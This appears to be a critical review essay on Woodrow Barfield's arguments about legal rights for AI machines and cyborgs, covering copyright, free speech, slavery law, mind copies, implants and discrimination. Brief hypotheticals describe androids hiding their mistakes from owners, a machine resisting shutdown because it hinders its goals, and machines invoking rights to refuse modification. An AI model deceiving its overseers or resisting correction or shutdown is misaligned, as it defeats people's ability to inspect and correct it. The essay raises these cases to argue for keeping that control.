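In chapter 3, Barfield argues that the beginnings of a law for machines already exist. An "artificially intelligent brain" consists of software, algorithms and chips, and American copyright law covers software. He cites Apple v. Franklin (1983), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright protects source code, the machine-readable object code made from it, operating systems, and programs stored on chips. He observes that there is a law of software but no "law of neurons" (p. 80). He writes that someone who copied an AI's software without permission would be stealing its mind (p. 77). That would infringe copyright, but scanning a human brain and copying its thoughts would not.

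Barfield himself says that the protection belongs to the copyright owner. Apple won the case, but its computers gained no rights. Copyright law lets the owner of an AI's software copy, alter or sell it, and doesn't stop the owner from deleting it. A mind with rights of its own would want protection from these powers. Barfield answers on page 79 that robots emancipated from their owners might use copyright to protect their own speech. But they would have to be legal persons before they could own a copyright, so copyright law can't make them persons.

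On page 78 he goes further and suggests that copyright may protect an artificial brain's memories and thoughts once they are fixed in its circuits. A later case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, counts heavily against this. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court reasoned partly that the Act is written for authors who can own property, have a lifespan and can leave heirs. It also rejected Thaler's argument under the "work made for hire" rule, which Barfield had considered for avatars in 2006.

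The outcome is awkward for Barfield's theory. Copyright can protect code that human engineers wrote, and their employer usually owns that copyright, but it does not cover thoughts that the machine produced without a human author, although these are the part of an artificial mind most nearly its own. Barfield saw some of this difficulty in 2015, when he warned (p. 90) that existing law may give neural networks limited protection because nobody can define their trained state in advance.

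His free-speech argument has a similar weakness. The Supreme Court held in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) that creating and disseminating information is speech, and in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) that video games communicate ideas and so receive protection. Barfield thinks the second ruling could be a precedent for an AI that claims rights to its speech. But the party that won was a trade association of game companies, and the ruling gave no rights to the games themselves.

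The law professor Tim Wu objected that the First Amendment exists to protect human beings from state censorship, and that extending it to computers would raise our machines above ourselves. Barfield replies on page 88 that computers are improving exponentially, so within a few decades courts may have to decide how far the protection of machine speech extends. He may well be right, but that is no reason for courts to decide in the machine's favour. Wu's objection is about whom the amendment is for, so Barfield can't answer it by pointing to more capable computers.

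Companies have since raised free speech as a defence in lawsuits over harmful chatbot conversations, which the Institute for Family Studies regards as very close to claiming personhood for AI. But the defence can rest on the rights of people instead. When a mother sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide, the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected. At the We Robot conference in 2021, Birhane, van Dijk and the law professor Frank Pasquale presented a paper arguing that corporate rights, rather than human rights, are the best analogy for robot rights, which they regard as a warning. They have a point under present law, since the company that owns a chatbot would be the first to benefit from the chatbot's freedom of speech.

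### Slavery and the fear of revolt

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in 1865. Barfield suggests on page 79 that it may one day make human ownership of an AI questionable, but on page 284 he worries that an AI claiming to be sentient could not rely on it. A 2012 case supports his worry. A federal court in California dismissed a claim that the marine park SeaWorld was holding five orcas in slavery, ruling that the amendment protects only human beings. Given that ruling, a court is unlikely to extend the amendment to software without new law.

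Barfield wants new law partly to protect people. He predicts that without it, extreme inequality could lead to "civil disobedience against humans". He writes on page 266 that machines without rights will oppose human control with increasing severity, and on page 218 that how people treat machines now may set a precedent for how machines treat people later.

This reasoning assumes that machines will want rights. Enslaved people wanted freedom because they had lives and families of their own before the law recognized them. A machine's goals depend largely on how people build and train it, and a developer who fears a revolt could try, perhaps unsuccessfully, to avoid building a machine that resents its position. A machine could also resist control for reasons unrelated to its legal status. Being switched off would hinder almost any goal it pursued, and it would still have that reason to resist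 if it could vote and hold a bank account.

The argument from fear of revolt also conflicts with the argument from sentience. On page 45 Barfield would spare a conscious machine only if it posed no threat, but on page 284 he treats the threat as the reason to grant rights. A conscious machine that would never rebel has a strong claim under the first approach and hardly any under the second, while the reverse is true of a dangerous machine with no feelings. Fear may be a reason to bargain with a powerful machine, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves rights.

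### Rights that obstruct safety

Barfield is at least as concerned with protecting people from machines as with protecting the machines themselves. On page 281 he calls for legislation against the existential threat that artificial superintelligence could pose, and says there is no time to delay. He also considers, on page 222, giving androids a right to bodily integrity, which they could use to refuse modifications, including upgrades that might affect their memories.

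Suppose a manufacturer finds that 10,000 household androids have learned to hide their mistakes from their owners. The safe course is to inspect their memories, retrain them and switch off any that don't improve. If each android has a constitutional right to control its own body and mind, the manufacturer may first need its consent or a court hearing. The androids that most need correction might be the best at persuading a judge that they are conscious and harmless.

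Barfield offers the start of a solution on page 73, where he lists other people's proposals, including regulations that would give AI certain rights and deny it others. A legislature could forbid gratuitous cruelty to machines that may be sentient while keeping the power to inspect them and shut them down. This would resemble the "protective laws" for social robots that Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, has proposed and modeled on laws for pets. Such laws wouldn't require personhood. On page 218, Barfield says he would go much further than Darling because androids will soon be much smarter than pets. But he had said earlier that a machine's intelligence would not stop him from unplugging it.

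A constitutional amendment is a poor tool for such selective rights. It needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and repealing it takes another amendment. Machines may improve a great deal in the time it takes to pass both. If a statute gave a machine too much protection, Congress could correct the mistake with an ordinary vote.

### What he wrote later

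Barfield granted in 2015 that no AI was yet advanced enough for anyone to consider making it a legal person (p. 266). His interviews the next year dealt mainly with cyborgs. He told the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that the greatest danger was that "our technological progeny", a phrase that includes enhanced human descendants, might have values alien to ours. Asked about government policy, he recommended research funding, open-source software and safety regulation, but didn't mention rights for machines. In an interview for the Tech and Law Center, he added to the usual definition of a cyborg that the technology must be able to compute and must work in a closed loop, measuring the effect of what it does and adjusting. He didn't withdraw the case for personhood in either interview, and he may have left it out because the interviewers were interested in cyborgs.

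Barfield still makes the comparison behind the equality argument in his chapter *Cyber-Humans and Robotics*. In its abstract, he compares people who have implants with robots that use similar computing technologies to "restore, upgrade, or enhance their bodies". He presents this as a source of legal and policy issues, but doesn't propose in the abstract that both should have the same rights.

His tone is more cautious in a post for Cambridge University Press about a handbook he edited with Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Ugo Pagallo. Barfield (2024), in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, says that contributors discuss important questions, including whether AI entities should have the rights of legal persons. In 2015 he wrote that personhood would eventually have to come. An editor introducing other people's chapters has reason to sound neutral, so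 this is only weak evidence that he changed his mind. He still hopes that people and intelligent robots will flourish together, and he still thinks superintelligence is possible by mid-century.

Barfield also writes in the post that people seem "hard-wired" to treat technology as they treat other humans, and that they react to humanoid robots as if the robots had minds. This damages his earlier argument. If he is right about people, then a robot that convinced him it was conscious would have given him only weak evidence that it was, because he would be inclined to believe it anyway.

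## Rights of technologically enhanced people

Unlike a machine, which would have to acquire rights, a cyborg already has them, because anyone who gets an implant was a natural person before the operation. The questions for cyborgs are whether technology can remove or change their existing rights, and whether people who live with it need new ones.

### Staying a natural person

On pages 4 and 5, Barfield reports the view that cyborgs will keep human rights because enhancement will spread gradually. This view is a forecast about public opinion, and it is least reassuring for the first adopters, because they are the most likely to meet hostility.

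Technologically enhanced people don't need a new grant of legal personhood. In most legal systems, a human being becomes a natural person at birth and remains one until death, however much of the body is artificial. A legislature could change this. Some older legal systems, for example, declared certain convicts "civilly dead" while they were still alive.

Later in the book Barfield is less sure. On page 274 he follows the physicist Sidney Perkowitz in accepting that an artificial limb does not make anyone less of a person. He then asks about someone whose organs are mostly artificial, or whose implants have changed her memory or personality, and says the established meanings of personhood and identity will have to change.

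Existing law handles changes in memory or personality better than Barfield suggests. Dementia can destroy a man's memory and a head injury can change his personality, but he still owns his house and is still married. If he can't manage his money, a court may appoint a guardian, who acts for him because he remains a person. An implant that changed him as much would raise the same question about his capacity to make decisions.

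A mostly artificial body raises no harder legal questions until surgeons start replacing the brain. A patient with an artificial heart is legally alive, but most American states also treat people as dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Suppose surgeons gradually replace a woman's brain with chips until no living tissue is left, and she goes on talking and working as before. A lawyer for her heirs could argue that her brain has stopped functioning and that she died at some point during the treatment. Her own lawyer would answer that the chips are now her brain. Legislators didn't write the statutes with such a patient in mind, and Barfield is right here that a definition needs work.

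### Linked minds and copied minds

Barfield also imagines people whose brains are linked so closely that they are no longer stand-alone individuals. He asks on page 276 whether the law would then treat the linked minds like a corporation. Corporations have fewer rights than natural persons, so he wonders whether more enhancement could mean fewer individual rights.

When ten people form a company, however, the law recognizes the company as an eleventh person, and each of the ten keeps the right to vote. A legislature could likewise give a network of minds its own legal status without taking any rights from its members. Canadian law already treats two people with linked brains as separate persons. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and each seems to sense some of what the other sees.

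Barfield's worry is more convincing if the members can no longer decide anything separately. Ten linked people who always vote the same way look rather like one voter with ten ballots. But married couples often vote alike too, so a legislature would need good evidence that the ten minds had become one.

Martine Rothblatt argues in *Virtually Human* (2014) that a "mindclone", a digital copy of someone's mind, would share that person's legal personhood. Barfield doubts this, especially if the person is still alive (p. 244).

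If Anna copies her mind on Monday, then on Tuesday both she and the copy remember buying her flat and marrying her husband. If they are one legal person, a creditor could make Anna pay a debt that the copy ran up without telling her. If the copy is a separate person, it doesn't own the flat and isn't married.

*Introduction to Special Issue "Human Enhancement Technologies and Our Merger with Machines"* (Barfield and Blodgett-Ford, 2021) summarises a paper in which Sayoko Blodgett-Ford, who teaches law at Boston College, proposes that all living and all conscious beings should have a vote. She also warns that people without enhancements could lose their say if certain enhancements become common among voters. Her proposal would formally protect their right to vote, but copied minds, like copied androids, could outvote them.

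Replacing a patient's neurons with chips one by one could produce the same machine as copying a person, running exactly the same software, but a court would have a reason to treat the patient and the copy differently. Nobody else claims to be the patient, whereas Anna, the person who was copied, is still alive and wants her flat. If Anna had died during the copying, that reason would disappear, and the copy's claim would be much stronger.

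### Patents on part-human beings

Barfield asks whether a cyborg with 49 per cent human genetic material could be patented (p. 68). He starts from Diamond v. Chakrabarty (1980), in which the US Supreme Court held that an inventor could patent a living thing, in this case a bacterium engineered to break down crude oil. Patents on animals with some human genes followed, such as the Harvard "oncomouse", which scientists use to study cancer. Barfield says that the Patent Office refuses patents on humans, but that this leaves the question of human-machine combinations "largely unanswered".

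Congress had mostly answered this question four years before Barfield's book came out. Under section 33 of the America Invents Act of 2011, "no patent may issue on a claim directed to or encompassing a human organism". A person with a bionic arm is plainly a human organism, so a patent claim that covered her would fail, although the inventor could still patent the arm. The Act doesn't define "human organism", so it's unclear whether the creature with 49 per cent human genes would count as one, but that problem comes from genetic engineering and has little to do with implants.

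In *Law, Cyborgs, and Technologically Enhanced Brains*, Barfield and Williams (2017) ask whether a patented artificial hippocampus, a device for storing memories, would be controlled by its inventor or by the person who has it in her head. A few months later, the Supreme Court partly answered this question in a case about printer cartridges, holding that a company that sells a patented article can't use the patent to control what the buyer does with it afterwards.

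Software is different because companies usually license it, and Barfield and Williams wonder whether a wearer would have to accept new terms to get an upgrade. There might also be no upgrade. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving people with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. A right to own the implants would not have helped these people, because they needed someone with a duty to maintain the devices.

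### When a device counts as part of the body

The artist Neil Harbisson sees only in shades of grey, and an antenna attached to his head turns colours into sounds. After a long dispute, the British authorities let him keep it on for his passport photograph. Barfield suggests on page 8 that by doing so they may have recognised him as a cyborg. He thinks it will now be hard to call the antenna an optional accessory, so anyone who tries to pull it off could be committing battery, as if they had injured his face.

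Harbisson's passport photograph doesn't prove that the passport office considers his antenna part of his body. Border officers use the photograph to check who someone is, so it makes sense for it to show what he normally looks like. Barfield points out that courts have counted touching a person's cane as touching the person for the purposes of battery, and that hats and bags can count too. Harbisson's antenna has at least as much protection as a hat, and that protection doesn't depend on the photograph.

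Whether a device is part of the body matters more when somebody else owns it. Suppose a man leases a bionic arm and stops paying. The leasing company may be able to repossess the arm like a car if it is only equipment, but if it is part of him, the company has no more right to it than a hospital has to a kidney it transplanted. Barfield and Williams say the line between rights in property and the rights of humans blurs once people view a device as part of their body. The wearer's feelings are a poor test, though, because people also get attached to ordinary property such as cars. A better test would be how much harm removing the device would do and whether the wearer could get a replacement.

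In 2012, Steve Mann was at a McDonald's in Paris, wearing a camera and display attached to his skull. He showed the staff a doctor's letter explaining that the device would not come off without special tools. He says they threw him out by force, while McDonald's denied any physical altercation. As a natural person, Mann could have gone to court over the incident.

### Searching and changing an enhanced mind

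Cognitive liberty is a person's freedom to control their own thoughts and brain without outside access or interference. Barfield and Williams argue that free speech depends on it, because people can only express what they are able to think.

Barfield and Williams draw on Riley v. California (2014) for protection against searches. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, and the Chief Justice remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for part of human anatomy. Barfield and Williams want the highest protection for the contents of a mind. They say courts should at least treat a memory implant like a closed briefcase, which police generally need a warrant to open. They concede that the comparison may not hold once the implant is connected to a network.

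A warrant requirement would protect recorded memories less than the law now protects natural ones. Suppose police suspect a woman of robbery, and she has an implant that records what she sees. With a warrant, they could copy the recording. If she had only her natural memory, she could refuse to answer their questions, because the Fifth Amendment protects her from having to testify against herself. It generally doesn't protect the contents of records she made voluntarily beforehand. She is still a natural person with every right she had before getting the implant, but her right not to testify against herself has become much less useful. This is the most plausible way for a cyborg to lose protection.

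The government might also want to change what is in someone's head. When a court found Charles Sell, a dentist charged with fraud, unfit to stand trial, prosecutors asked to give him antipsychotic drugs against his will. In 2003 the Supreme Court set aside the order to medicate him, but it held that such orders are lawful under strict conditions, including that side effects are unlikely to make the trial unfair. Barfield and Williams fear that a court could use the same reasoning to order changes to an implant's software. A court might do so if the change only repaired a fault, but an order to edit the defendant's memories ought to fail the Supreme Court's test, because a defendant who misremembers what happened can't help his lawyers defend him.

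Cognitive liberty also covers the freedom to alter one's own mind, but Barfield and Williams have less support from the courts on this point. They describe the case of Hardison, a defendant in Britain who argued unsuccessfully that laws against psychotropic drugs infringed his freedom of thought. Someone who wanted a banned implant to sharpen her thinking could expect the same result.

In "Cyborgs and Law: Reflections and Musings", a short paper in the conference volume *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (Michałowska, 2022), Barfield proposes a bundle of rights for cyborgs. It includes mental privacy and "psychological continuity", which would stop other people from altering someone's identity or behaviour. In 2015 he had wondered whether a changed memory might affect a cyborg's personhood. In the 2022 paper he treats such a change as a wrong done to a person, which fits existing law better.

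He also wrote in 2022 that no specific regulation protected brain data. This was slightly out of date, because Chile had amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026.

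These American laws mainly restrict companies and wouldn't stop police with a warrant from copying the data on the robbery suspect's implant. Barfield notes that judges have already indicated that pacemaker data could serve as evidence. His other example, a murder conviction in India that relied on a brain scan, is less worrying than he makes it sound, because India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that investigators can't impose such tests on suspects without their consent.

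### Unequal abilities

Since 2008, American courts have had to ignore aids such as artificial legs when they decide whether someone is disabled, although ordinary glasses still count. Congress made this rule partly in response to Sutton v. United Airlines (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that two short-sighted sisters were not disabled because glasses corrected their sight. Barfield points out the odd result that a woman who swapped a healthy leg for a superior artificial one would be disabled in law (p. 146). If all but one of her colleagues did the same, only the colleague with natural legs would not be disabled.

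The result is odd but mostly harmless. The law would protect the woman from being penalised for her leg, and she could ask for adjustments at work, though she would need few while the leg worked. The older approach did more harm, because a worker who managed well with a prosthesis could lose the right to complain when an employer rejected him for needing it.

The colleague with natural legs has a better grievance. He has no impairment, so disability law doesn't help him if the employer prefers enhanced workers. Barfield gives a sharper example on page 5, where an applicant with no enhancements and an IQ of 120 competes for a job with a cyborg who scores 260. No real test could give a score of 260, which is more than ten standard deviations above the average, but a lower score would raise the same question. Barfield asks whether choosing the cyborg is discrimination. Under present American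 law it generally isn't, because employers may prefer the more able candidate for a job that calls for ability.

Any unfairness probably arose earlier, when one candidate could afford the implant and the other couldn't. If an implant costs $200,000 and raises a salary by $50,000 a year, the buyer recovers the cost in four years, but only people who can raise $200,000 can buy one. Public loans for implants might reduce this unequal access, but it would remain if employers were simply forced to ignore the difference in ability.

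Benjamin Wittes and Jane Chong also connect discrimination with access in *Our Cyborg Future*, a 2014 report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. By Barfield's account (p. 231), they argue that the law may have to protect cyborgs whom employers reject because of their modifications, and also people who can't afford modifications or don't want them. Loans wouldn't help people who don't want modifications, but a ban on employers requiring implants would. Barfield noted in 2022 that several American states already forbid employers to require microchips. Even with such a ban, a worker who refused brain surgery could apply for jobs but might never be hired.

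### Looking like a cyborg

Barfield predicts that cyborgs and androids will suffer discrimination because of how they look (pp. 229–241). He cites the American "ugly laws" as a precedent. Chicago fined people up to 50 dollars for appearing in public if they were "diseased, maimed, mutilated" or deformed enough to be unsightly, and it repealed the law only in 1974. Such laws show that cities were willing to legislate against bodies they disliked. But the laws were aimed at disabled and poor people (one that Barfield cites was called an "Unsightly Beggar Ordinance"), who were in a much weaker position than a professor wearing expensive electronics.

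There is little direct evidence about bias against cyborgs. Barfield cites an unpublished survey by Jessica Barfield for a sociology course at Dartmouth College in 2014. Respondents expected people with cyborg technology to face significant bias, and none expected them to face no bias. He doesn't say how many people answered, and they were predicting how the public would behave, not showing how they themselves would treat a cyborg. In the same volume as Barfield's 2022 paper, the sociologist Steve Fuller describes a more direct study by Aleksandra Łukaszewicz and Paweł Fortuna, which found that Harbisson scored slightly lower than a human on two components of personhood, agency and experience. That finding doesn't show that people would discriminate against him, for example by refusing him a job.

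Barfield's best-known examples are the assaults on Mann and Harbisson, but both were largely prompted by concern about filming. He writes on page 58 that the restaurant staff reacted mainly to Mann's ability to record video, and on page 229 that the policeman who assaulted Harbisson was worried that Harbisson was filming. A woman with an artificial leg gives strangers no such reason to object. A law against appearance discrimination might not have helped Mann, because the restaurant could have replied that it would ban anyone's camera. He needed a rule for customers who can't take their cameras off. Such a rule could require the restaurant to serve him and require him to stop recording while he ate.
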